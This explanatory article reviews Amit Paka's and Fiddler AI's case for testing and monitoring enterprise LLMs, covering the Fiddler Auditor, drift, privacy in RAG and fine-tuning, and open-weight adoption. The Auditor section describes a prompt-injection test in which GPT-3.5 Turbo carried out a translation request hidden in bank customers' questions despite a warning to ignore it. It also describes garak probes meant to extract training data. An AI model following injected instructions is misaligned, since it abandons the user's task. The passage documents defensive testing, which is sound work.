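# Amit Paka on the risks of generative AI and large language models for enterprises

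## From monitoring predictive models to the first warnings about generative AI, to April 2023

Amit Paka is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Fiddler AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems. Since March 2023 he has argued, alone and with colleagues, that businesses should test generative AI before they release it and monitor it afterwards. Generative AI models produce text, images or other content on request. Most of Paka's warnings concern large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text and which produce text in reply to a prompt (a user's question or instruction).

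Paka came to the subject from product management. *The control plane for autonomous AI* (2026), AI Accelerator Institute's programme entry for an April 2026 talk, lists earlier jobs at Microsoft, Samsung and PayPal. In 2021 he was Fiddler's chief product officer. The security firm CrowdStrike announced plans to buy Fiddler in November 2026, as Deutscher reported in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

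### A business built on predictive models

Fiddler's first customers used predictive models, which take the facts of a case and return a score or a category, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or whether a payment looks fraudulent. Paka explained how he came to worry about such models in *Model Performance Monitoring and Why You Need it Yesterday* (2021), an episode of a machine-learning podcast that Fiddler sponsored. At Samsung, where he led the team behind its shopping apps, he wanted to know whether people would buy a Samsung product through a chatbot. A model picked 300,000 people from a database of 21 million, and Samsung aimed a million-dollar advertising campaign at them. Paka then wanted to know why the model had picked those people and whether they were the wrong audience, but he ran into what he called a lack of transparency. It was also hard to compare two versions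 of a model. The data team ran the old one for a week and the new one the week after, so any difference in results might have come from the week rather than the model.

Krishna Gade, whom Paka knew from graduate school and Microsoft, had a similar problem at Facebook, where he worked on tools to explain why a story appeared in someone's news feed. The two founded Fiddler with Manoj Cheenath in October 2018, according to the YesPress online profile *Krishna Gade*. By June 2021, investors had put $32 million into Fiddler in a single funding round (Vanian, *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup*, 2021).

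Lending is the clearest example of what the software did. In an interview that month, condensed in Fiddler AI's *Fiddler X AWS Startup Showcase*, Gade and Paka said a bank could run male and female applicants through a loan model, compare the decisions, and see which factors drove them. As a cautionary example, they cited the credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs, where a husband and wife in one household received limits that differed tenfold and a regulator opened a probe. The gap did not prove bias by itself, since spouses can have different credit histories, but a bank that cannot explain the gap cannot settle whether bias caused it. Regulation helped create the market. Paka said on the podcast that the customers with budgets were those already subject to rules requiring transparency, and he cited SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance for banks.

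In 2021 Fiddler named this work "model performance management". Paka promoted the idea, though Fiddler AI credits the written proposal of 22 March 2021 to Gade alone. In Fiddler AI's *Introducing ML Model Performance Management*, Gade borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling systems that change. A dishwasher runs for its set time however dirty the plates are, while cruise control adjusts the engine according to the car's speed. Gade argued that most companies ran their models like dishwashers. He proposed a central system that would log training data and predictions, alert engineers when performance shifted, help them trace the cause, and feed what they learned into the next round of training.

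The analogy depends on being able to measure results, as a speedometer measures speed. A lender has a rough equivalent, because borrowers eventually repay or default. Paka acknowledged on the podcast, however, that teams sometimes have no "ground truth", the real outcome against which to check a prediction. A chatbot's answer to a customer may never be checked against a real outcome.

Paka turned to LLMs around the new year of 2023 in Fiddler AI's *Five enterprise AI trends following a breakthrough 2022*, which he signed alone. The tone was mostly enthusiastic, and he forecast "hockey stick growth" in the use of AI. He also wrote that LLMs had amplified existing worries about bias and added new ones, such as how artists could opt out of having a model imitate their work. He predicted that the law would require monitoring and explainability, starting with the European Union's AI Act, which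 he expected to be adopted in 2023, a year earlier than it was.

### Terms

The arguments that followed use several terms. A *hallucination* is false or unsupported output that the model presents as fact. *Toxicity* is hateful, harassing or otherwise abusive language, whether from the user or the model. *Privacy leakage* is the exposure of personal or confidential data through a model's training, prompts or outputs. *Robustness* is how well a model keeps giving acceptable answers when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Testers check it with *perturbations*, which are small changes to a prompt, such as a paraphrase.

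*Model monitoring* means continually measuring a deployed model's inputs, outputs, cost and speed. *Observability* means also recording enough detail to find out why a system behaved as it did. A *guardrail* is an automatic check that can block or redirect an input, output or action while the system runs. Companies adapt models to their own needs by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, or by *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

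### March 2023: running LLMs as an operation

On 14 March 2023 Paka and Gade published Fiddler AI's *LLMOps*. LLMOps is the work of choosing, adapting, deploying and monitoring LLMs in an organisation. The term is modelled on MLOps, which covers the same work for machine-learning models in general. Paka and Gade wrote that ChatGPT had shown the technology was ready and that companies now had to run it at scale.

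Much of the article is about cost. Paka and Gade put the cost of training an LLM at between $1 million and $10 million. Their example was the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, which took 1,022,362 hours of chip time. That is about three weeks on 2,048 chips, or roughly $4 million at $4 an hour per chip. Most companies would therefore use a model that someone else had trained. They could host an open model themselves, which Paka and Gade expected to become the norm in the long run, or send requests to a provider's model through an API (a connection between two pieces of software) and pay for what they used.

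Either way, the costs continued after training. OpenAI charged $400 for a million calls to its embedding model, at a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) per call. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. Paka and Gade thought embeddings were at least as important as the models themselves. A reserved, lightweight version of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's Foundry platform cost $78,000 for three months. From figures like these, they concluded that a cheap, fast application would need "comprehensive monitoring infrastructure". That conclusion goes well beyond what the prices support. High prices are a reason to track spending, which is already possible in part from the provider's invoices.

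Paka and Gade's better reasons concerned quality. They called incorrect output the most common problem with generative models, with Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing as prominent examples. They ranked the trouble users have rewording a prompt until it works second, but gave no counts to support the ranking. They also named bias, opaque output, unsafe content and differences between model versions, and recommended monitoring for all these problems.

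### April 2023: eight risks and a "missing link"

Three weeks later, on 4 April, Paka, Gade and a colleague, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, made the case more fully in Fiddler AI's *The Missing Link in Generative AI*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had recently outlined the layers of technology behind generative AI: the applications, the models, and the hubs where developers share models. The three added a layer for monitoring, the "missing link" of the title.

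They listed eight risks: inaccuracy, cost, lack of interpretability, bias and discrimination, threats to privacy, weak robustness, fake and misleading content, and copyright. These risks differ in kind. Cost is an ordinary business problem, while copyright depends largely on the data the developer used to train the model, before any customer began to monitor it. The authors proposed no measure specific to copyright or privacy.

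Paka, Gade and Kenthapadi treated bias and interpretability separately. They advised companies to look for bias by studying where the training data came from, checking that it represented different groups, examining the embeddings, and comparing the model's performance across groups. A company that uses GPT-4 through an API can compare performance across groups but can do very little of the rest.

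They acknowledged that interpretability research had far to go. They saw promise in chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning along with its answer, but warned that this reasoning could be faulty and still convince people. Kenthapadi (2023), in *Deploying Trustworthy Generative AI*, a set of conference slides from that September, reproduced an example from another research group that supports this warning. Asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible, a model answered yes, since the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the prompt was biased towards the other answer, the model said the sentence was implausible because "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. Both explanations read well, but neither mentions the bias in the prompt, so a company that logged them as a record of how the model decided would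 have had an inaccurate record.

### What the authors would measure

The April article has seven headings for monitoring. Two of them, cost and latency (the delay before an answer arrives), are easy to monitor because software can record both exactly. The authors priced 750,000 words of generated text at $30 from GPT-4 and about $11 from its competitor Cohere, so a running total per provider shows where money is going. Their example for latency was the image model Stable Diffusion, which took more than five seconds per picture on high-end chips. Rising latency can be a sign of an outage or an overloaded system, and tracking it lets a company notice the problem before customers start to leave.

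Correctness is harder to monitor. Paka, Gade and Kenthapadi proposed collecting user feedback through buttons like those Google had put in Bard. A company could use the negative feedback to fine-tune the model or decide to switch to another. They would also monitor prompts, because users who keep rewording a request or report a poor result show where the model frustrates them. For safety, the company would collect reports of objectionable answers and requests, then replace the model or add constraints.

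Under "performance", the authors made their most important concession, which was that for generative models "the notion of “correct” response(s) is often ill-defined", and that even where a company can score answers, it may not be able to do so in real time. As a substitute, they proposed converting incoming prompts to embeddings, comparing them with an earlier baseline, and treating a shift as a sign that performance may have fallen. Such a change over time in a model's inputs or behaviour is usually called drift. In their demonstration, the measured drift in OpenAI embeddings changed as the mix of news topics changed. This shows that the method can detect a change of subject, but not that it can detect worse answers, since a model may handle new topics well or fail on old ones without any drift.

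The last heading was comparing versions. In an A/B test, some users get the old version while others get the new one. Paka's team at Samsung had been unable to do this. With shadow traffic, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users never see its answers. This is the soundest of the proposals for judging quality because it holds the requests and the period constant, although someone still has to decide which answers are better.

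### How far the argument holds

Paka argues that companies that want to adopt generative models need to monitor them, because the models fail in ways that are hard to score and the failures appear during use.

The first step is well supported, but whatever makes an answer hard to score before release also makes it hard to score afterwards. User feedback only partly fills the gap. Most people ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a fluent hallucination gives them no reason to press the thumbs-down button. Someone whose personal data appears in a stranger's chat can't flag the answer either, because they never see that chat.

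Fiddler AI's *Top 5 Questions on LLMOps* collects ways around this that speakers suggested at a Fiddler event that spring. Josh Rubin, Fiddler's director of data science, proposed combining likes and clicks with ratings from a second model, such as a toxicity score. The second model could rate every answer instead of the few that users rate, but it would make its own mistakes. Saad Ansari of Jasper, which sells an AI writing tool, said that a standard benchmark had missed things his customers cared about, so Jasper had devised its own measures. He gave the example of a marketing customer who wants more likes on LinkedIn. A company can often find a measure that fits its purpose this way, but likes don't show whether a post is true.

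The authors' examples are awkward evidence for the second step. They cited Bard for a wrong answer in a widely viewed advertisement, after which shares in Google's parent company fell, and Bing for basic errors in its first demonstration. Both were promotional material, and a careful fact-checker could have caught the mistakes beforehand, so the cases support testing before release at least as strongly as monitoring after it. The variety of what people type, which the authors mentioned only in passing, is a better argument for monitoring. No test set can contain every prompt that customers will think of, so some failures will appear only after release.

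Paka and his co-authors wrote in both articles that model performance "degrades over time", but drift needs a more careful explanation. A model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) does not decay by itself. Its performance can fall because customers ask about new products or facts go out of date, and a provider may also replace the model behind an API. This last possibility is probably the strongest reason for a company that rents a model to keep checking it. ABI Research's *GPT Problems Are Back in the News with Evidence of Model Drift* summarised findings that the accuracy of GPT models at identifying prime numbers had dropped from over 90% to about 2%. Such a steep drop on one narrow task may reflect a change in how the models answer more than a lost ability, but a business that relied on the old behaviour would have needed to notice either way. Running a fixed set of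 test questions every week would catch such a change without any analysis of customers' prompts.

The conclusion is too strong if the authors meant it literally. They wrote that faster adoption could "only happen with maturation of tooling", yet the same article described companies already using generative AI to help financial advisers search for information, detect fraudulent accounts and tutor students. The claim is much easier to defend as advice to careful companies, and the case for it grows with the harm that a wrong answer can cause.

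Fiddler had a commercial interest in this argument because it sold the missing link. Twelve days before the March article, Gade had posted on social media that the risks of LLMs were why monitoring them was "so critical", in a post reprinted by the newsletter Cerebral Valley. Agreement within the industry adds little, since other vendors had the same interest. John Dickerson of Arthur, a rival that also sold monitoring, called it "extremely important" for LLMs in production that same month, in SiliconANGLE's *Arthur shows ‘what’s cooking’ in large language models for optimal performance* (2023). The financial stakes have since grown, as CrowdStrike is buying Fiddler. CrowdStrike has not published a price, but Deutscher relays a report of $495 million for Fiddler and a second start-up together, with about four-fifths of it, or just under $400 million, thought to be for Fiddler. Simplify's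 company profile, *Fiddler AI*, lists the expected closing as the fourth quarter of CrowdStrike's 2027 financial year.

None of this makes the argument wrong. Anyone can check whether "correct" is hard to define or whether providers change their models, and the authors volunteered points that did not help a sale, such as that monitoring often has no right answer to measure against. Their commercial interest shows more in what they left out. Neither article reports a deployment in which monitoring caught a failure before it did damage, and neither gives the cost of monitoring, though both give costs for nearly everything else. They also omit cheaper options, such as keeping a log file, having staff read a weekly sample, or not using the model for medical questions at all. According to Ansari, Jasper had developed its measures itself.

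## Testing before release: the Fiddler Auditor, 2023

Paka's articles of March and April 2023 dealt mostly with monitoring models in use. On 23 May, Fiddler released the Fiddler Auditor, a free tool for testing models before release. Amal Iyer, the Fiddler data scientist who created it, wrote the announcement with Kenthapadi. Paka was not a co-author, but the announcement cites the April article he wrote with Gade and Kenthapadi to support finding a model's weaknesses before launch. He recommended the Auditor himself in August, together with Fiddler's monitoring product, in the last paragraph of Fiddler AI's *Four Ways that Enterprises Deploy LLMs*.

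### How the test works

The Auditor tests a model with the same question worded in several ways, as a company's customers would word it. A developer writes a prompt and, if possible, the answer the model should give. Another LLM then paraphrases the prompt, five times in Fiddler's demonstrations. The tested model answers the original and every paraphrase. The Auditor then compares the answers and highlights the failures in a report.

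If the developer supplies a reference answer, the Auditor compares each reply with it, and Fiddler calls the result correctness. Otherwise, the Auditor checks whether the replies resemble one another, and Fiddler calls the result robustness.

A reference answer partly avoids the problem of defining a "correct" response, raised in the April article, because someone at the company decides what counts as correct for a limited set of questions. But in Fiddler AI's *AI Forward*, a recorded workshop from November 2023, Iyer told developers to expect to spend a lot of time putting together a test set.

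Two good answers rarely match word for word, so the Auditor's standard comparison is semantic similarity. A program called a sentence transformer turns each answer into an embedding. If *a* and *b* are the embeddings of two answers, their cosine similarity is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The denominator divides that sum by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. Answers that mean nearly the same thing should score near 1, and unrelated answers near 0. The developer sets a threshold (0.7 in Fiddler's demonstration), and any answer that scores below it fails.

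Developers can also write their own checks and prompt alterations, for example to test for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the input are meant to divert a model from its task. Iyer tried this on a chatbot for an imaginary bank by adding an unrelated translation request to customers' questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the translation, even after Iyer added a warning to ignore such requests. A version that OpenAI had released that week ignored the request. One harmless test is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker, but the result is another example of a provider's update changing how a model behaves.

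### One question about a drink

The announcement's example, detailed in Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Auditor* demonstration video, used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The question was which popular drink science had proven to extend life by many decades, and the reference answer was that no drink had done so. The developers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. The model gave the desired answer to one of the five paraphrases. Iyer and Kenthapadi concluded that it "generates hallucinations for simple paraphrasing" and that releasing it unchanged would lose users' trust.

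The video complicates that conclusion, because the model also failed on the original wording, answering red wine. It was wrong on five of the six wordings. The question assumes that such a drink exists, and the model mostly accepted that. Asking the question once would have exposed the fault. The only effect of rewording it was to produce one right answer, which is encouraging because it means a better prompt might help.

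One pass in five is a pass rate of 20%. If each paraphrase counts as an independent trial, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so the result is consistent with anything from a model that almost never handles this question properly to one that usually does. The lower end is the pass rate *p* at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of passing at least once in five tries, so that 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025. The upper end is the pass rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of passing at most once, so that (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.025.

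Narrowing the estimate to within about five points of 20% would take roughly 250 paraphrases. That number is optimistic because one model's paraphrases of the same sentence tend to resemble each other, and the test would still cover only a single question about drinks. The test does prove that the failure exists, and where a wrong answer could hurt someone, one failure may be reason enough to hold back a release.

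Iyer's example of an imaginary bank makes a better case for the tool. The chatbot's instructions mentioned that the bank "also" provided mortgages and said nothing about student loans. When a customer asked how to apply for a student loan, the reference answer was an apology for not knowing. Only two of six wordings of the question passed. When asked for the steps involved in applying, the chatbot made some up. Iyer then changed "also" to "only", and all six passed. A developer could find and fix that fault in minutes, before any customer saw it. But Iyer retested the new instructions on the question that had prompted the change, so a developer would need a separate test to find out whether they also stop the chatbot from inventing, say, a car loan.

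### How a pass or a failure can mislead

A paraphrase can change a question's meaning. For example, if the rewording of the drink question had dropped the part about scientific proof, the reference answer would no longer have fit. The procedure in Fiddler's announcement does not include a check for this.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows what such a step involves. The researchers had 285 questions about whether a model would attend first to a living subject or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each question once and was told to keep every fact and both options. Two other models judged each rewrite separately, and the researchers discarded it if either judge objected. They kept 262, so about one rewrite in twelve failed, although some may have failed for awkward English or for changing too little. The researchers found no statistically reliable shift in four models'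 choices with the accepted rewrites.

The similarity score can also mislead. "One popular drink has been scientifically proven to extend your life" differs from the truth by a single word, and its embedding may be very close to the reference answer's. "None" is correct but may score below 0.7. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, advises against general-purpose measures such as cosine similarity for most applications and recommends pass-or-fail checks for the errors that matter to the particular product. Iyer had also conceded that embeddings might not work well for more advanced uses, and offered a larger model as a grader instead.

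A model can still be consistently wrong, which is the hardest problem. Iyer asked the bank's chatbot about the penalty for letting a savings account fall below its minimum balance. The chatbot's instructions listed no such fee, but it invented one of $10 a month. Two of the five paraphrases of the question produced the same $10 fee, and GPT-4, acting as the grader, passed both answers as consistent. It flagged the answers to the other three because they differed from the original answer. Under this rule, a response saying that the chatbot did not know would have failed because it differed from the invented fee.

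Iyer presented varying answers as a sign of hallucination, which is reasonable, since a model that keeps changing its answer probably lacks the fact. But consistency is weak evidence that an answer is correct. For anything a company can look up, such as its own fees, comparing the model's answer with a reference answer is much safer than checking for consistency.

### Privacy leakage and the comparison with garak

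The announcement listed the exposure of private information among the dangers of LLMs. Fiddler AI's post about the same launch, *Fiddler Introduces End-to-End Workflow for Robust Generative AI*, stated that robustness testing helps to find weaknesses that can cause such exposure. The tool itself offered little help with this. *Fiddler-auditor*, a record of the tool's releases by the security company Safety, lists added checks for toxicity and web addresses but none for private data. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Auditor* product page is inconsistent. One answer includes privacy among the things the Auditor evaluates, but the main description names only robustness, correctness and safety and assigns measuring personal data to Fiddler's monitoring platform.

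Paraphrasing is also the wrong way to test for leaked training data or bias. To find leaked data, a tester needs prompts designed to draw it out and a way to recognise it, and rewording an ordinary question about loans provides neither. Testing for bias requires a different method, such as the comparison of male and female applicants that Gade and Paka had described for loan models. A developer could build either test with the Auditor's custom functions, but would have to do most of the work.

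The scanner garak, which NVIDIA now maintains, comes closer on privacy. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe "probes", each of which sends prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure. Some try to make a model repeat its training data. "Detectors" then examine the answers by searching for telltale words or using a trained classifier. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the word searches catch only problems someone already knows about. The current version has more than 190 probes and by default collects five answers to every prompt, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Because garak can also paraphrase prompts, it covers part of what the Auditor did.

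Each garak probe has a built-in definition of failure, so a company can run it without preparing anything, but garak has no information about whether a particular bank offers student loans. The Auditor starts from the company's own questions and answers, so the company defines what counts as failure. A careful company would want both kinds of test.

It would probably have to get the second kind elsewhere, because Fiddler appears to have stopped maintaining the Auditor. Snyk's *fiddler-auditor*, a package-health page, dates the last release to 8 November 2023, the week of Iyer's workshop, and rates maintenance as inactive. The code last changed on 11 March 2024, according to a listing by Enterprise DNA. Fiddler AI's list of technical articles, which runs to July 2026, has nothing on the tool after July 2023, and its *Fiddler Documentation* now lists a separate evaluation kit. Others can still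 adapt the code, but its licence, the Elastic License 2.0, forbids offering the software to others as a hosted service. Because of that restriction, the tool does not meet the usual definition of "open source", the term Fiddler uses for it.

### Are newer models still sensitive to paraphrase?

When the Auditor came out in 2023, the wording of a prompt could greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from the same year, in which the best and worst prompts scored 45 percentage points apart. Later work suggests that some of this sensitivity came from how the answers were scored.

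*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions for each set. When an automatic method scored the probability of each answer option, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the version. When another LLM judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation across versions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The Auditor's results call for the same caution, because its similarity threshold can also fail a right answer for its phrasing.

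Hua and colleagues concluded that models are more robust than researchers had believed. However, their human markers found that for 27% of questions, some of the 12 versions led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. These differences can average out in a benchmark score, but a customer who happens to use a wording that fails still gets a wrong answer.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o paraphrased the questions in three ways, and the researchers separately introduced word-level faults such as typos, missing words and stray spaces. A model judge and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the worst variant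 of each kind.

| Model | Paraphrases | Word-level faults |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 |

Paraphrasing barely changed most scores. GPT-5 was the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Typing errors lowered every model's scores more than paraphrasing did. This suggests that the typo test Fiddler added in the Auditor's second release may now find more faults than the paraphrasing test it advertised.

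The small numbers may also make the models look better than they are. Romanou and colleagues point out that an LLM's paraphrases tend to standardise the language, which could make a question easier for a model to answer than a hurried customer's version. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) raises the related objection that researchers usually choose paraphrases that keep the meaning but vary the words, and seldom look for the wordings most likely to make a model get its facts wrong. A company with existing customers can avoid some of these problems by testing with questions they have typed, mistakes included, provided it removes their personal details first.

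## Deployment choices and monitoring in production, 2023 to 2024

### Testing and monitoring become one product

On the day Fiddler AI released the Auditor, two of its employees, Sree Kamireddy and Karen He, published a second announcement that described the tool as part of a larger product. They wrote that a company would test its prompts and models with the Auditor, release the application, and then track toxicity, delay and cost on a dashboard. It would use what it learned to rewrite prompts or fine-tune the model, and test again.

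This loop is a better argument than either half alone, because monitoring can supply questions that the test set missed. Paka made the link more concrete that September in Fiddler AI's *How to Monitor LLMOps Performance with Drift Monitoring*. The questions and expected answers that a company collects for testing can also serve as the baseline for judging later traffic, so a company that has prepared for testing has already done part of the preparation for monitoring. It does not need to buy both from the same supplier, though, because a team can copy failed prompts from any log into any test set.

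Karen He announced the expanded product on 7 November 2023 in Fiddler AI's *Monitor and Analyze LLM Hallucinations, Safety, and PII with Fiddler LLM Observability*. Paka and his co-authors had proposed no measure for privacy in April. Fiddler now offered to track personal and proprietary information, along with hallucination, toxicity, drift and user feedback, but the announcement gave no error rates for these measures. Customers could also define their own measures, such as one that combined the price of each call to OpenAI with the number of answers users rejected. For example, if 10,000 answers cost $200 and users reject 2,000, each remaining answer costs 2.5 cents instead of 2.

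Karen He tied the launch to President Biden's executive order on AI from the previous week, which she said required enterprises to share LLM safety results before release. At the end of the article, she described the requirement more narrowly, writing that developers of powerful systems had to share test results with the government. That description does not cover a bank that pays to use another company's model for a chatbot.

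Later that month, in Fiddler AI's *Achieve Enterprise-Grade LLM Observability for Amazon Bedrock with Fiddler*, Paka and his colleague Danny Brock explained how to connect Fiddler to Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to models from several developers. In their setup, the customer turns on logging, and Bedrock saves each prompt, any source documents and the answer to a file. Each new file triggers a small program that sends the contents to Fiddler, which compares them with a baseline and flags possible problems.

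Fiddler works from the log, so it flags a response only after the model has given it. This can help a company prevent later leaks, but it is too late to stop the one that was flagged. The setup also creates more copies of whatever customers type. Medical details, for example, end up in both the log file and Fiddler's system unless the company removes them first. Paka and Brock listed privacy among the risks of generative AI but did not mention the risk from these extra copies.

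In March 2024, Paka and Gade described monitoring as a standard part of any LLM application, less than a year after calling it the "missing link". Fiddler AI's *The New Stack for LLMOps* compares LLM software to the LAMP stack, four programs (Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP) on which developers built many early websites. Paka and Gade called their version "MOOD", for models, observability, orchestration (the software that connects the parts) and data. They wrote that all LLM-powered applications were being built on it, but also that only "a handful" of companies had LLMs in production.

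The comparison is also loose, since a website built on LAMP stops working without its database, while a chatbot keeps answering without observability. Paka and Gade made a stronger point that companies using several models at once need one place to compare them. Using several models has become common. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, cites a report by Andreessen Horowitz that 37% of enterprises were running five or more models.

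Gade and Paka announced another $18.6 million from investors in December 2024, bringing the funding round that began in 2021 to about $50 million. They planned to spend part of it on LLM observability. According to Fiddler AI, one investor, the consultancy Capgemini, intended to build Fiddler into a service for its clients. The funding is evidence that investors expected demand, but the announcement contains no results on whether customers had fewer failures.

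### Four ways to deploy a model

What a company needs to test and monitor depends on how it uses a model. In an August 2023 piece for Fiddler AI, Paka described four ways to use one, from the easiest and cheapest to the hardest and most expensive. The table gives his account of each.

| Method | Cost | Data needed | Hallucination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Cheapest to start, but heavy traffic can get expensive | At most a few examples in the prompt | No specific claim | No specific claim |
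| RAG | Longer prompts make each call slower and dearer | Company documents; suits a company with too few examples to fine-tune | Less likely, but still possible | More risk, because prompts carry company data |
| Fine-tuning | Demanding to set up, then cheaper per call | Typically tens of thousands of examples | Better answers, but no specific claim | Less risk, because prompts carry less data |
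| Training from scratch | A few hundred thousand to a few million dollars | A very large specialised dataset | Highest quality, but no specific claim | No specific claim |

Paka's example of training from scratch was BloombergGPT, a financial model with a dataset of 700 billion tokens. Few companies have a similar dataset, so most will choose among the other three methods.

Paka thought fine-tuning offered a better return as a company's data grew and its uses became more critical. Whether it saves money depends on traffic. Suppose fine-tuning costs $5,000 and removes 1,000 tokens from every prompt, at $1 per million tokens. The company saves a tenth of a cent per call and recovers the $5,000 after five million calls, provided the fine-tuned model costs no more to run. If the company's prices or policies change before then, it may have to fine-tune again, whereas with RAG it could replace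 a document.

RAG software picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, so the model can read the answer instead of relying on what it learned in training. Paka's claim about RAG and hallucination was suitably cautious. He warned that the result depends on the quality of the documents and the search, but he gave no figures.

Even a good RAG system can make mistakes. If the search finds the right passage for 90 questions out of 100, and the model reports it accurately 95% of the time, about 86 answers will be accurate reports of the right passage. For the ten questions where the search fails, the model should say that it doesn't know, but models easily invent something instead, as the chatbot for Iyer's imaginary bank showed. An accurate report can also be wrong if the document is out of date. A company using RAG therefore needs to check separately whether the search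 found the right passage, whether the answer matches it, and whether the passage is true.

### Where private data ends up

Paka warned that RAG increases privacy risk because models had reportedly memorised data that passed through them. His explanation omits that a model can memorise a document in a prompt only if someone later uses that prompt for training, because answering a question does not change the model's weights. Before sending anything confidential, a company should find out whether the provider keeps prompts, for how long, and whether it trains on them.

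Sending the document to the provider still discloses it, even if nobody trains on it. The provider's staff might read it, or an attacker might steal it from a log. RAG can also leak data without memorisation, for example if the search retrieves a salary file for an employee who has no right to see it.

Fine-tuning avoids some of this, as Paka said, because the company no longer has to repeat background material in every prompt. But training on that material changes the model's weights. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tried to extract personal information from fine-tuned models, using synthetic and real datasets. They concluded that fine-tuning on sensitive data carries a "substantial risk" of memorisation and leakage. Paka's concern about RAG therefore applies more directly to fine-tuning, the method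 he recommended as safer.

A company can test a model for memorisation before release. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron, repeating some messages more often than others. They then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and let it continue, counting an extraction only if the model reproduced every digit. A company could run the same test with invented phone numbers planted in its own training data, which would avoid putting anyone's real number at risk.

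A company's choice of fine-tuning method also affects how much training data the model memorises. A common method called LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2 and Llama 3 models and found that LoRA led to far less memorisation, with almost no copying of training text. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different test, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Methods that changed the model's parameters revealed more than methods that tuned only a prompt, and the gap grew with model size.

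Low average leakage may not be enough, because extracting 0.01% of 50,000 customer records would still expose five people's data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites results in which average scores hid leakage concentrated in individual records. It also cites evidence that how often personal data appears in the fine-tuning set affects memorisation, so an employee's phone number repeated in the signature of thousands of support emails deserves particular attention.

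Removing such details before training is the obvious precaution. Szep and colleagues also compared four technical defences and found that methods applied after training generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, greatly reduced leakage in some settings but could make training unstable. With RAG, a company can delete a document from its store and limit who may retrieve it, both of which are harder once the information is in a model's weights.

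### The forecast about open models

A company can also keep its data away from a model provider by running a model on its own machines. In March 2023, Paka and Gade wrote for Fiddler AI that "hosted open source models will be the norm in the long term", because they would cost less and companies would own them. They gave no date, so the forecast can't be strictly disproved, but nearly four years later there is some evidence to compare it with.

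Most of that evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and much of it comes from gateways, services that pass a company's requests to different models. Blake (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that open-weight models' share of tokens on Databricks' gateway rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. More than 10,000 organisations contributed data, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). On Vercel's gateway, the share rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. In August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens but only 14% of estimated spending, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.

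Those August figures imply that a token from an open-weight model cost about an eighth as much as one from a proprietary model. Paka and Gade were right about lower cost, although part of the gap may reflect companies giving cheap models the easier work. The saving is smaller among the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored slightly lower.

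Other evidence points to much slower adoption. Kulp (2026) wrote in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open-weight models were "far from the norm in enterprise AI" in August 2026, although they were more popular in heavily regulated industries. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) states that three providers handle about 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through APIs. Its writer works for Reflection, an open-model developer with an interest in warning about that concentration. A count of API use may also leave out the models that companies run themselves.

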